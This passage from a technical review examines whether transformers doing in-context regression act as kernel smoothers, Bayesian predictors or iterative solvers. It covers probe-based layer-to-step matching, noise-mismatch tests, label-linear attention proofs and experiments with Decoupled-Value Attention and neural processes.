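for d-dimensional inputs whose coordinates have variance 1/d. This has the same form as the single gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' linear attention layer. It is only a rough version of ridge regression. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the coefficients it implies are on average 64% of the true ones. Higher odd degrees add the details that identify individual pool tasks.

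The degree-three term depends only on the pool's mean and covariance, while memorising requires higher-order statistics such as skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). A large pool of tasks drawn from a normal distribution nearly matches that distribution's higher-order statistics, so there is less to memorise. Turnbull and Simon therefore argue that the pool's closeness to a normal distribution matters, not its size. In three dimensions, they chose four tasks that together had zero mean and equal variance in every direction. A random-feature network trained on these four tasks generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised them after 10⁹ prompts.

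They also tested the theory on 12-layer transformers with pools of 256 tasks. With ordinary kurtosis in the pool, the network memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of that level delayed memorisation, and a pool built to remove the kurtosis kept the network generalising throughout training. This strongly supports the theory's account of what transformers memorise, but it does not show that they compute with a kernel on prompts. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), which studies functions that vary along one direction of the input, likewise finds that more diverse tasks narrow the performance gap between trained and new tasks, both for a kernel learner and for one that learns features.

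A method with no attention and no layers that could act as solver steps also succeeds on new tasks, temporarily approaches ridge regression and depends on task diversity. These behaviours are therefore not evidence that a transformer runs a solver on its context, though they are commonly taken as such. Very close numerical agreement with ridge regression would at least rule out the degree-three formula.

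### Attention that builds features

Even a transformer that performs regression on the context need not use attention as the kernel. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, construct one in which the early attention layers do arithmetic. For each input x they compute a list of features v(x), such as 1, x, x² and higher powers, or the pieces of a spline (a curve made of joined polynomials). A final linear attention layer then predicts

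$$\hat y(x_*)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,v(x_i)^\top\Big)S^{-1}v(x_*),\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\big[v(x)v(x)^\top\big]$$

For functions that these features can represent, the prediction approaches the least-squares fit as the context grows. But the construction stores the inverse of S in the weights, and S is an average over the training inputs, whereas kernel ridge regression computes its correction from the inputs in the context.

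The difference appears when the input distribution changes. Suppose the only feature is x itself, the labels are noiseless and the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, so S = 1/3. If the test inputs are uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, their mean square is 1/12, and the network's prediction converges to a quarter of the correct value, so adding examples does not correct the error. This is an example of what the sceptics suspect, that a network can perform regression accurately on its training distribution with a method that is wrong elsewhere.

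Hsu and colleagues do not show that training produces this mechanism. In experiments on degree-four polynomials, they measured how the error falls with more examples and more training prompts. An ordinary softmax transformer had about the same error as the architecture in the theorem, so we cannot tell from the error curves which features, if any, either network built.

### What the Bayesian reply covers

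Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that it predicts many of these failures, since a Bayesian predictor fitted to one prior should err when the data come from another. This would explain why the transformer performed poorly on new tasks after training on a small pool, where it matched the exact Bayesian predictor, including its errors. It would also explain Wang and colleagues' finding, because a posterior never gives weight to functions that the prior excludes. Yan and colleagues interpret their noise-mismatch experiment as evidence of a solver with a fixed regularisation parameter, but the result fits the Bayesian reply equally well.

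If the wrong prior is the problem, information about the right one should help. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a transformer on many sequences in which datasets from the relevant prior came before the target context. The transformer matched Bayesian predictors that were given the prior, even for priors outside the training range.

The reply does not apply to Liu and colleagues' result. Their normal prior gives some probability to coefficients of every size, and 20 noiseless examples determine five coefficients exactly. An exact Bayesian predictor would have recovered the larger coefficients, so the network erred because it failed to approximate that predictor.

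It also doesn't cover errors that arise only because the inputs follow a new distribution. The posterior conditions on the inputs in the context, so the exact Bayesian predictor remains the best one if the prior over functions is unchanged. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for their architecture, such a shift adds to the Bayes gap by an amount proportional to the distance between the two input distributions. The featurizer's error in the example above is of this type.

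Transformers can also do better than the Bayesian predictor for their training prior, as they do above the diversity threshold. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a more extreme case. They trained ten-layer transformers on linear functions in ten dimensions whose coefficient vectors had length 1 and lay within a fixed angle of one direction. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks did about equally well on vectors in every direction, including nearly opposite ones that were excluded from training and that the Bayesian predictor would give zero probability. With noisy labels, the transition came at about 135 degrees.

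This result also counts against a simple version of the local-match view, because the networks generalised well outside their training region. A defender of the Bayesian view could say that the networks had in effect learned a broader prior, though Goddard and colleagues leave open what that prior would be. But a prior chosen after seeing the errors can explain almost any result, so an experimenter testing the Bayesian view has to fix the prior before comparing predictions.

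## Do trained transformers run the solver?

A network's final output is weak evidence that it runs a solver, so two 2026 papers looked for better evidence. Yan and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2-style network and compared its intermediate layers with the steps of known algorithms. Kang and colleagues trained networks with much of their solver's structure built in, and tested whether depth, normalisation and context length had the effects their theorems predict.

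### A prediction from every layer

Yan and colleagues drew functions from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the labels. They trained separate networks on five-dimensional inputs from the surface of a sphere, a cube and a normal distribution. Each network had 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 256 numbers per token. The networks received x and y in separate tokens, passed information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and learned to predict the label at every context length up to 40 examples. Training took 500,000 steps of 64 new sequences each. The maximum context length rose from 11 examples to 40 over about the first 30,000 steps.

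Such a network gives a prediction only after its last layer. To get one from every layer, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate linear probe on each layer to predict the label. A probe is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers in the query's token, plus a constant. Each probe also trained for 500,000 steps.

They then ran four classical methods for kernel ridge regression on the same 256 test sequences. In the table, κ is the condition number of the system, and the last column describes the results for spherical inputs.

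| Method | Steps needed grow with | Error over successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned Richardson iteration | κ after preconditioning | Falls smoothly, as it does across the transformer's layers |
| Conjugate gradient | √κ | Levels off within a few steps |
| Gradient descent on the coefficients | κ² | Still above the transformer's final error after 200 steps |
| Nesterov's method (gradient descent with momentum) | κ | Still above the transformer's final error after 200 steps |

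### Matching layers to steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, had proposed a way to put numbers on such comparisons, called similarity of errors. For one test sequence, let $e_\ell$ be the list of errors that layer ℓ's probe makes at each context length, and let $s_t$ be the same list for a solver stopped after t steps. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, averaged over test sequences:

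$$\text{SimE}(\ell,t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e_\ell\cdot s_t}{\|e_\ell\|\,\|s_t\|}\right]$$

The similarity equals 1 if the two methods make proportional errors on every sequence. A layer's best-matching step is the solver step t with the highest similarity. If each layer performs the same number of solver steps, the best-matching step should increase linearly with depth.

With spherical inputs, preconditioned Richardson iteration had the highest similarity of the four methods in 11 of the 12 layers. Its best-matching step rose almost linearly from layer 2 to layer 10, with an R² (the share of variance that a straight line explains) of 0.976. Yan and colleagues excluded layer 1, which they treated as a warm-up, and the last two layers, which they treated as already converged. They found a similar rise for the other two input distributions, and the R² stayed high with one, two or four heads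 per layer. In 24-layer networks, Richardson iteration still matched best, but the rise was closest to linear in the earlier layers.

The match was weaker with a different kernel or with linear attention. The spherical experiment was repeated with functions from an arc-cosine kernel, which describes very wide networks of ReLU units with random weights. With this kernel, Richardson iteration was the closest method in only 7 of 12 layers, and the R² fell to 0.9275. With linear attention in place of softmax, no single method matched both the error curves and the steady progress across layers. This would be expected if softmax supplies the solver's normalisation, but linear attention also lacks the exponential, so the experiment does not show which of the two matters.

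### How specific the match is

An R² of 0.976 over nine layers is good evidence against the best-matching step doubling with every layer, but not against a moderately curved relation. A straight line fitted to layers 2 to 10 would have an R² of 0.68 if the step doubled with every layer, but 0.966 if it grew as the square of the layer number.

High similarity of errors is also fairly easy to achieve, because all methods are scored against the same labels. Part of each label can't be predicted from the context, both because of noise and because the examples don't determine the function, and every good predictor shares this part of the error. On the sphere with 40 examples, the transformer's squared error relative to the noiseless function was 1.15 times that of exact kernel ridge regression. The exact method's errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from the context and query, so the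 cosine between the two sets of errors should be about 1/√1.15 = 0.93, whatever caused the extra 15%. Label noise raises it further. Since the shared error raises the similarity for every accurate method, fairly small differences can decide which one matches best.

The spherical experiment also provides little evidence about the preconditioner. By symmetry, every point on a sphere has the same expected similarity to another random point. With 40 examples, the row sums of K average about 17 and typically vary by only about 7%, so dividing by them is almost the same as changing the step size. Yan and colleagues set the step size separately for each context, so Richardson iteration without a preconditioner would have given nearly the same curves. That method, which is Cheng and colleagues' functional gradient descent, was not one of the four methods.

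The same symmetry applies to the arc-cosine kernel, so I doubt the paper's suggestion that a poor preconditioner explains the weaker match there. A simpler explanation is that softmax attention on a sphere computes Gaussian similarities directly but has to approximate arc-cosine ones.

The trained network also cannot be running the theorem's circuit as written. Its 12 layers allow only three iterations. On the sphere, with many examples, three iterations recover only about 48% of a function's linear part and 8% of its quadratic part. The resulting error would be far more than 15% above the exact method's. If the network is running a form of Richardson iteration, each layer must do the work of several steps.

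### The linear case

Fu and colleagues used a similar argument to reject gradient descent for linear functions. They trained 12-layer networks on Garg and colleagues' linear task and retrained the output layer at each depth. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, so they concluded that these layers do something more sophisticated than gradient descent.

A better match was Newton's method for inverting a matrix. With S = XᵀX, it improves an estimate M of the inverse by repeating

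$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_kX^\top y$$

Layers 3 to 9 each made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient steps needed to match them grew exponentially with depth. A second measure, which compares the linear coefficients implied by each method's predictions, showed the same pattern.

Newton's method and gradient descent are more closely related than this contrast suggests. If both start from the same multiple η of the identity matrix and the labels are y = Xw\*, then

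$$w_k^{\text{Newton}}=\big(I-(I-\eta S)^{2^k}\big)w^*=w_{2^k}^{\text{gradient}}$$

Each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps completed, so three iterations per layer multiply it by eight. The two methods pass through the same predictions at different speeds, and only the best-matching steps can tell them apart. (Fu and colleagues start Newton's method from a multiple of S, which changes the details but not the doubling.)

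The same identity holds for kernel systems, where successive steps of Newton's method would match Richardson steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Yan and colleagues did not test Newton's method, but the nearly straight line they found is evidence against it. Methods whose step sizes vary from layer to layer remain untested.

Conjugate gradient also behaved differently in the two cases, converging more slowly than the transformer on linear functions and faster on Gaussian process functions. One possible reason the cases differ is the amount of storage each method needs. Newton's method updates a whole matrix, which is 20 × 20 in the linear task but has as many entries as the number of examples squared in the kernel task. Richardson iteration updates one number per example.

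Fu and colleagues also tested inputs that varied ten times as much in half of the directions as in the others, with new directions for every sequence. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. They claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, not Newton's method specifically, because another such method, BFGS, also showed a linear match. They also cite later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can reach similar speeds, which makes it even harder to identify the method the transformer approximates.

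### What a probe can show

On the Alignment Forum, Blaine, who runs the group AI Safety Tokyo, criticised the wider claim that transformers perform gradient descent on their activations, partly because the match was imperfect in von Oswald and colleagues' deeper and softmax networks. Blaine also suspected that GD++ fitted well because it gave the researchers extra quantities to adjust. One reader replied that GD++ closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression, which would make it a less arbitrary choice.

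Another reader pointed to the tuned lens, a set of linear probes that predict a language model's next token from each layer, as evidence that these models refine a prediction step by step. Blaine answered that probes should improve with depth in any network, because each layer builds more useful features from those of the previous layer. An image classifier detects edges before faces, and a probe can identify a picture more easily from faces, but the early layers don't contain a preliminary answer. A single probe that works at every layer would be better evidence, since it would show the network keeps updating one quantity in a fixed format.

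This objection applies to both regression studies, which fitted a new readout at every layer. Falling error across layers is therefore weak evidence that the network runs a solver. The match with one solver's errors is stronger evidence, but a fitted readout can still combine features into a prediction that the network never forms or uses.

The probes also test for a gradually improving prediction in the query's token, but the solver that Yan and colleagues construct need not keep one there. It stores the running coefficients in the example tokens and assembles the prediction at the query only in the last two blocks. In Cheng and colleagues' version, which updates a fitted value in every token, the query's token would hold such a prediction. To test the coefficient version, an experimenter could look for the coefficients in the example tokens, then change one and check whether the prediction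 changes by the amount the solver implies. Yan and colleagues report no such intervention on activations, so their evidence is correlational.

### Changing the noise

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a network trained at one noise level adjusts to another. At 40 examples, they compared the transformer with two exact predictors. The first set λ to the test noise variance, and the second kept it at the training noise variance, 0.0025. The table gives squared errors on the sphere, divided by the first predictor's error.

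| Test noise (standard deviation) | Transformer | Exact prediction with the training noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 (as in training) | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| 1.0 | 4.30 | 5.59 |

The transformer did not adapt. With a noise level of 1, its error was more than four times what it could have been. The ratio was smaller for the other input distributions, at 2.90 for the cube and 1.25 for the normal distribution.

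This failure is consistent with the Gaussian process analogy. The predictor in the last column is a Gaussian process with a fixed noise variance of 0.0025, and it does not adapt either. Every training sequence had the same noise level, so the network was not trained to treat large fluctuations in the labels as noise. Adapting would be correct only under a prior in which the noise level varies.

The differences between the last two columns are more informative. The transformer did worse than the fixed-noise predictor on clean labels and better on very noisy ones. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a solver that stops after 12 layers, before it has fully fitted the labels. A solver stopped early would behave this way, but so would other predictors. The average squared error of any label-linear predictor, measured against the noiseless function, has the form

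$$\text{error}=A+B\,\sigma_{\text{test}}^2$$

where B is the average sum of the squared weights on the labels. For such a predictor, the nine noise levels in the full test measure only two numbers. The transformer behaves roughly as if it had a larger A and a smaller B than the exact method. Exact ridge regression with a larger λ would also have both properties, without stopping early.

### Networks built like the solver

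Kang and colleagues tested depth and context length more directly, but in networks that could hardly have learned a different kind of algorithm. The attention layers had the right type of kernel built in. Even in the more flexible version, the query and key matrices stayed diagonal and the weights kept the construction's pattern of zeros. They also hard-coded the step that turns a mean and variance into a normal distribution, leaving only two scaling factors to learn. Because the design fixed much of the construction's structure in advance, the models' success does not show that ordinary training would discover it.

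The experiments show how well such a solver works after training has tuned it. Kang and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the number of output bins from 16 to 256, and measured the error as the total variation distance from the exact predictive distribution. Adding layers or bins reduced the error, both for linear functions and for functions from a Gaussian kernel. The error fell roughly as a power of the depth, which is slower than the exponential rate in their theorem. The two results are compatible because the theorem gives an upper bound whose rate depends on the context, and an average over many exponential rates can look like a power law.

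Normalisation had the predicted effect. They trained 32-layer networks with eight-dimensional inputs on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on contexts of 40 to 200. The error stayed stable across all these lengths with normalisation, but without it rose sharply on contexts shorter or longer than those used in training. This is strong evidence for their account of step sizes, at least in networks of this design.

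They also measured how often the label fell inside the network's 90% prediction interval. These networks had 16-dimensional inputs and were trained on 64 to 256 examples.

| Layers | Coverage at 256 examples | Coverage at 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.0% | 84.8% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| 32 | 90.5% | 89.7% |

Deeper networks kept their intervals accurate at four times the longest training context, as one would expect if longer contexts need more solver steps. But the shallow network erred in a surprising direction. A solver stopped early overstates the variance, and by more than the error that stopping adds to its mean. Write A for K + σ²I, k for the similarities between the query and the context, and R for (I − ηA)ᴸ, the part of the problem that plain Richardson iteration has not solved after L steps. The variance that the stopped solver reports exceeds its actual average squared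 error by

$$k^\top A^{-1}(I-R)R\,k$$

With a step size below half the convergence limit, this is never negative, so the intervals should contain the label more than 90% of the time. The eight-layer network's intervals contained it only 84.8% of the time, a gap too large to be chance with 4,096 test samples. The formula applies only approximately here because it is for the unnormalised iteration, but the shallow network was probably not running the constructed algorithm with too few steps. Its layers may instead have learned settings that compensate for the missing depth at the training lengths but fail on longer contexts.

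A further experiment drew each function's length scale and noise level from nine combinations. At 1,024 examples, the 32-layer network's 50% intervals contained the label 59.8% of the time, and its 95% intervals 94.0% of the time. One likely reason is that the construction's pattern of zeros prevents the labels from affecting the predicted variance. The network would then be unable to infer the noise level from the labels, as exact Bayesian prediction does, and would have to compromise on intervals that are too wide for some functions and too narrow for others.

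Kang and colleagues applied a 32-layer network to house prices in Sacramento, with longitude and latitude as inputs. They fitted a Gaussian process to the data, trained the network on synthetic functions from that process, and compared their predictions on a map. The means and the 5% and 95% quantiles agreed closely except in areas with no nearby houses. The local-match view would predict this exception if training rarely included such isolated queries. The solver view can also explain it, because each layer of the normalised iteration multiplies the query's current value by $1-\eta\sigma^2/s$, where $s$ is the sum of the query's similarities to the context. Far from all the data, $s$ approaches zero, and once it falls below $\eta\sigma^2/2$, the value at the query grows with every layer instead of converging.

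## Should attention weights depend on the labels?

In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the weights $k(x_*,X)(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$ do not depend on the labels, so changing one label moves the prediction in proportion to the change and leaves every weight the same. Standard attention allows the weights to vary with the labels. In the prior-data fitted network of Müller and colleagues, for example, the query and key vectors come from tokens that combine x and y, so a label can affect how much attention its example gets.

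Some researchers have built networks that keep the labels out of the attention weights. If Gaussian process prediction is a good model of what these networks need to do, this restriction should not hurt performance when the kernel is fixed, but it could when the network has to infer the kernel from the labels. These experiments show what helps a network learn regression, but they don't show what an unrestricted transformer computes.

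### Label-linearity at any depth

Input-only attention makes a predictor label-linear if the rest of the network also treats the labels linearly. To prove this, let each token carry two streams of numbers. The first depends only on the inputs, and any network may process it. The second carries the labels. It starts as $s_i^{(0)}=y_i u$ for context example i, where u is a fixed vector, and as zero for the query. Each layer updates it by

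$$s_i^{(l+1)}=A_i^{(l)}s_i^{(l)}+\sum_j a_{ij}^{(l)}B^{(l)}s_j^{(l)}$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the matrices $A_i$ may depend on all the inputs in any way, but not on the labels. The claim is that at every layer

$$s_i^{(l)}=\sum_m y_m\,c_{im}^{(l)}$$

where the vectors $c_{im}$ contain no labels. This holds at the start, with $c_{ii}=u$ for the context examples and all other vectors zero. If it holds at layer l, substituting it into the update gives

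$$c_{im}^{(l+1)}=A_i^{(l)}c_{im}^{(l)}+\sum_j a_{ij}^{(l)}B^{(l)}c_{jm}^{(l)}$$

The right-hand side contains no labels either, so the claim holds at every depth. If the output is a fixed linear function r of the query's final label stream, the prediction is $\sum_m y_m\,r^\top c_{*m}^{(L)}$, a weighted sum of the labels whose weights depend only on the inputs. Extra heads add terms of the same form. An activation function or a normalisation step on the label stream would break the proof.

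Softmax weights are never negative, but the final weights on the labels can be, even when each layer computes only averages and differences. In the earlier example, the context inputs are at 0 and 1, the query is at 2 and the Gaussian kernel has a length scale of 1. One layer of smoothing gives the labels weights of 0.18 and 0.82. If the first layer also subtracts each context token's own smoothed value from its label, labels (1, 0) leave residuals of 0.38 and −0.38. A second layer then smooths these residuals and adds the result, 0.18 × 0.38 − 0.82 × 0.38 = −0.24, to the prediction, which falls from 0.18 to −0.06. The label at 0 now has a weight of −0.06 and the label at 1 a weight of 1.06.

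With enough layers, such a stack can approximate the mean of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel to any accuracy, because Kang and colleagues' recursion for the mean has exactly this form. But when the kernel is unknown, the Bayesian mean is nonlinear in the labels, as the earlier two-kernel example showed, so in general the stack cannot represent it at any depth or width.

### Attentive neural processes

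The design goes back to *Attentive Neural Processes* (Kim, Mnih and colleagues, 2019). Neural processes are networks trained on many functions to predict new values from a context. The original version encoded each pair (x, y), averaged the encodings and gave the average to a second network along with the query. Its predictions often missed even the context points. Kim and colleagues suspected that the equal weighting was the cause and took their remedy from Gaussian processes, where the kernel shows which examples are relevant to a query.

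Kim and colleagues replaced the average with cross-attention, in which the query attends to the context. The queries and keys come from the inputs alone, while the values come from encodings of whole pairs. The full model is not label-linear, because it also summarises the context in a random vector and can apply self-attention to the pairs, with weights that may depend on the labels. They justify the self-attention with the case where many examples overlap and the query needs to attend to only one or a few of them. Kernel ridge regression also corrects for overlap, but it does so through the matrix K, which depends only on the inputs, so overlap alone is not a reason to make the attention weights depend on the labels.

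"Attentive Neural Processes" tested the model without self-attention on one-dimensional functions drawn from Gaussian processes with varying kernel settings. One version used attention weights that had no trainable parameters and fell exponentially with the distance between the raw inputs. It underfitted much like the original neural process. Dot-product attention on learned encodings of x gave predictions that passed through almost all the context points but were jagged, and using eight heads made them smoother. Enlarging the original neural process's vectors helped, but it still reconstructed the context less accurately than the eight-head version did in a tenth of the training time.

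A learned similarity measure was clearly useful here, but the untrained one was at a disadvantage because its width was fixed while some of the functions varied quickly.

### What locality requires

Decoupled-Value Attention, the best-tested version of the input-only design, also draws on a theorem by Nagler about bias, the error that remains after averaging a network's predictions over many datasets from the same function. If the bias vanishes as the context grows, for every function in a rich class, and the influence of any single example shrinks quickly enough, then the predictor must be local. This means that, for some radius around the query that shrinks to zero, replacing all the labels outside it with labels from another function in the class has no effect on the prediction in the limit.

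The theorem relies on the fact that a rich class contains pairs of functions that agree near the query and differ elsewhere. The correct prediction is the same for both, so an asymptotically unbiased method has to ignore the distant labels that distinguish them. Locality is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of unbiasedness, since a predictor that always outputs 1 is local but biased. The argument does not apply to a narrow class such as linear functions, where distant examples are informative.

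Softmax attention with fixed weights is not local in this sense. Nagler proves that, as the context grows, the output of a one-layer transformer approaches an average over the whole data distribution that gives more weight to examples matching the query, so distant examples keep a fixed share of the influence.

Nagler then tested TabPFN on 500 simulated classification datasets with five normally distributed inputs. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 examples, roughly the size of the largest datasets in TabPFN's training. When the network was given only the examples nearest to the query, with the number of neighbours growing more slowly than the dataset, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

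The theorem concerns which examples affect the prediction, so locality gives no direct reason to keep labels out of the attention weights. Nagler's remedy is local, yet it leaves TabPFN's attention unchanged, so the weights can still depend on the labels of the remaining neighbours. Attention that uses only the inputs is a special case of the one-layer transformer that Nagler proved not to be local.

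### Decoupled-Value Attention

Sharma, Singh and Pareek (2025), in *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, separate the two roles completely. With trained encoders $\varphi_x$ and $\varphi_y$, their attention layer computes

$$Q=W_q\varphi_x(X),\qquad K=W_k\varphi_x(X),\qquad V=W_v\varphi_y(y)$$

Here K is the matrix of key vectors, not the kernel matrix. The rest is ordinary softmax attention, with the scores divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. An output head turns the result into probabilities over bins of y. The equations describe one attention step. In a deeper network, the attention weights still depend only on the inputs if every layer computes its queries and keys from a stream that never receives labels.

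Their first theorem covers linear encoders, $\varphi_x(x)=W_xx$. Let $A=(W_qW_x)^\top(W_kW_x)$ and suppose that A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The theorem states that

$$a_i(x_*)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(x_*-x_i)^\top A\,(x_*-x_i)}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

which is a Gaussian kernel with a different length scale in each direction. However, the proof drops the factor $\exp(x_i^\top Ax_i/2\sqrt{d_k})$, so the theorem needs the same condition as the earlier result for softmax attention: $x_i^\top Ax_i$ must be equal for all examples.

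The second theorem claims that the attention on distant examples vanishes as the context grows, even with nonlinear encoders. It assumes that every nearby example scores at least δ higher than every distant one, and it bounds the total weight on distant examples by

$$\frac{\text{number of distant examples}}{\text{number of nearby examples}}\;e^{-\delta}$$

For a fixed δ, the bound does not shrink, because both numbers grow together. If a tenth of the inputs count as nearby and δ = 3, the bound stays at 0.45 however many examples there are. This agrees with Nagler's result but not with the theorem's conclusion.

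The experiments are more informative. Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers, and networks that combine convolution with attention (CNNs), on functions drawn from a Gaussian process whose Gaussian kernel had a fixed length scale. They compared input-only attention with the usual joint attention, which uses the sum of the two encodings, and with a Gaussian process fitted to the same context. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths.

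| Input dimensions | Gaussian process | Transformer, joint | Transformer, input-only | CNN, joint | CNN, input-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 128 | 123 | 107 | 137 |
| 2 | 129 | 178 | 197 | 123 | 226 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 243 | 28.4 | 75.9 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 347 | 3,560 | 498 | 3,550 | 549 |

The restriction reduced the transformer's error from 71 to 8 times that of the Gaussian process in five dimensions, and from 10 to 1.4 times in ten dimensions. Six repeated training runs in ten dimensions gave the same ranking.

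There is no clear gain in one or two dimensions, and label noise probably hides part of any difference. A normal prediction with standard deviation s has an expected log loss of about ln s + 1.42, so the input-only transformer's loss of −3.11 in one dimension corresponds to s = 0.011. The noise therefore probably had a standard deviation of 0.01, although the paper lists 0.01 as the noise variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would add 100 millionths to every error in the first two rows.

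Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention rule matters far more than the rest of the architecture. The ten-dimensional results support this, but the five-dimensional results are less clear. In five dimensions, input-only attention reduced the CNN's error by only a third, while switching from a transformer to a CNN under joint attention reduced error by more than two thirds.

### Why the restriction helped

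In the headline result, input-only attention improved the validation loss by more than 50% in five and ten dimensions. This percentage depends on the units of the labels, because rescaling continuous labels shifts their log loss by a constant. In five dimensions the transformer's loss fell from −2.04 to −4.05, which Sharma and colleagues describe as an improvement of about 98.5%. If all the labels were ten times smaller, both losses would be 2.30 lower, and the same change would be a 46% improvement.

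The difference of 2.01 nats does not depend on the units. It means the input-only network gave the correct label about 7.5 times as much probability density, as a geometric average. In one and two dimensions, the transformer's loss also improved by about 0.5 nats although its squared error hardly changed, so the benefit there was mostly better uncertainty estimates.

Easier optimisation could explain much of the gain. A joint-attention network can also learn input-only weights, because its query and key matrices can map the label's direction to zero if the tokens are wide enough to encode x and y in different directions. A fully trained joint network of sufficient width should therefore do at least as well on the training distribution as one restricted to input-only weights. In ten dimensions, however, the loss of both joint networks stopped falling almost as soon as training began. This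 looks like a failure of training, not a limit on what joint attention can represent. Müller and colleagues also used joint tokens, and their network came very close to the exact posterior on five-dimensional functions.

The attention weights fit this explanation. In the input-only transformer, the first layer's weights fell roughly exponentially with distance, while the second layer's were nearly uniform. In the joint transformer, both layers had nearly uniform weights. Wakayama and Suzuki's construction shows that uniform weights can in principle allow good prediction, but the joint transformer's errors were large. Sharma and colleagues also tried Nagler's remedy of restricting the context to near neighbours on the joint networks. In one dimension, this reduced the error and, with a well-chosen number of neighbours, slightly beat input-only attention. In ten dimensions it did not help,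 because the network had learned almost nothing that selecting examples could improve.

Using one shared matrix for queries and keys gave nearly the same loss as using separate ones. A kernel treats its two arguments symmetrically, so this is mild evidence that a kernel-like similarity was enough for these tasks.

The network as a whole can still treat labels nonlinearly. Linear versions of the value encoder and output head worked as well as small neural networks, but the labels still pass through feed-forward layers and normalisation, and the head ends in a softmax over bins. The label-linearity proof does not cover these steps, and small errors do not show that the trained predictor is label-linear.

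The paper's explanation of negative weights also needs a correction. Sharma and colleagues say the value encoder and output head compensate for softmax weights never being negative. But if both are linear, they can only rescale a single head's average, so giving two examples weights of opposite sign takes several heads or layers.

### Fixed kernels and mixed priors

Sharma and colleagues also tried attention with a built-in Gaussian kernel, where the weights are proportional to $\exp(-\gamma\|q-k_i\|^2)$ for query vector $q$ and key vectors $k_i$. On smooth one-dimensional functions, its squared error was 140 millionths, compared with 190 for dot-product attention. In ten dimensions, its log loss was also slightly better (−1.50 against −1.29), but training was about four times slower. On functions from a kernel that combines a linear trend with a periodic part, it did worse than dot-product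 attention. They conclude that building in one kernel makes a network depend on that choice.

I think this conclusion is too strong, because apart from scale the two rules differ only in a factor that depends on the length of each key vector. The encoders are also trained, and a Gaussian kernel on suitable features can be periodic. For example, if the encoder wraps the inputs around a circle, points one full period apart coincide. So the failure shows only that this network did not learn such features.

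Mixed priors are a harder test for input-only attention, because the labels then carry information about the kernel. With 80 context examples, the squared errors in millionths were:

| Training functions | Joint attention | Input-only attention |
|---|---|---|
| Length scale 0.25 | 316 | 190 |
| Length scale 0.03 | 42,600 | 4,190 |
| Sum of two kernels with random length scales | 17,100 | 13,900 |
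| A random choice of these three priors | 24,300 | 2,990 |

Input-only attention did better in every row, including the last two, where the kernel varied. This is consistent with the theory, because several heads can average the labels over different widths, and the nonlinear layers after them can use the labels to choose among the averages.

The table has no exact Bayesian reference, so we can't tell how much of either network's error came from handling the unknown kernel badly. In the last row, the input-only network's error is 2,990, about half the average of the three errors above it (6,093). If the test for that row used the three priors equally often, even a perfect predictor could not have a lower expected error than the average of three perfect specialists. So either the specialised networks were far from optimal or the test used a different mixture.

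Another experiment shows that a fixed prior can lead to much larger errors. Sharma and colleagues tested their five-dimensional transformer on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function with a curved valley, and compared it with a Gaussian process that fitted a separate length scale for each input dimension. The transformer's error was slightly lower with 10 examples but almost 7,000 times higher with 500. The Gaussian process used the labels to choose its kernel, so its weights depended on them. The transformer had trained on only one length scale, so learning to adapt its kernel to the labels would not have reduced its training error.

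The practical case for input-only attention is speed. Sharma and colleagues used it to predict voltages in a power grid, a task with 64 inputs on which joint attention did not train successfully. The input-only transformer took 0.17 seconds to predict 32 voltages, while fitting 32 Gaussian processes took about 11 seconds. But the transformer's largest squared error across the voltages was 7 times that of the Gaussian processes when the loads varied by 5%, and 200 times when they varied by 50%.

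### Networks with a kernel built in

Other models add a kernel without removing the labels from attention. Jenson, Navott and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Neural Process*, introduced TNP-KR, which adds a trained kernel on the inputs to the usual attention score:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\sum_m\alpha_m\,\kappa_m(x_i,x_j)$$

After the exponential, each attention weight is the product of a label-dependent factor and an input-only factor. On Gaussian process tasks with varying length scales, the added kernel gave a slightly lower log loss than an ordinary transformer neural process with about the same number of parameters. The loss fell from −0.454 to −0.462 for one-dimensional Gaussian kernels, from 0.536 to 0.491 for periodic ones, and from 0.483 to 0.460 in two dimensions. The comparison doesn't include the exact posterior, so we can't tell from these figures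 how close either network came to Bayesian prediction.

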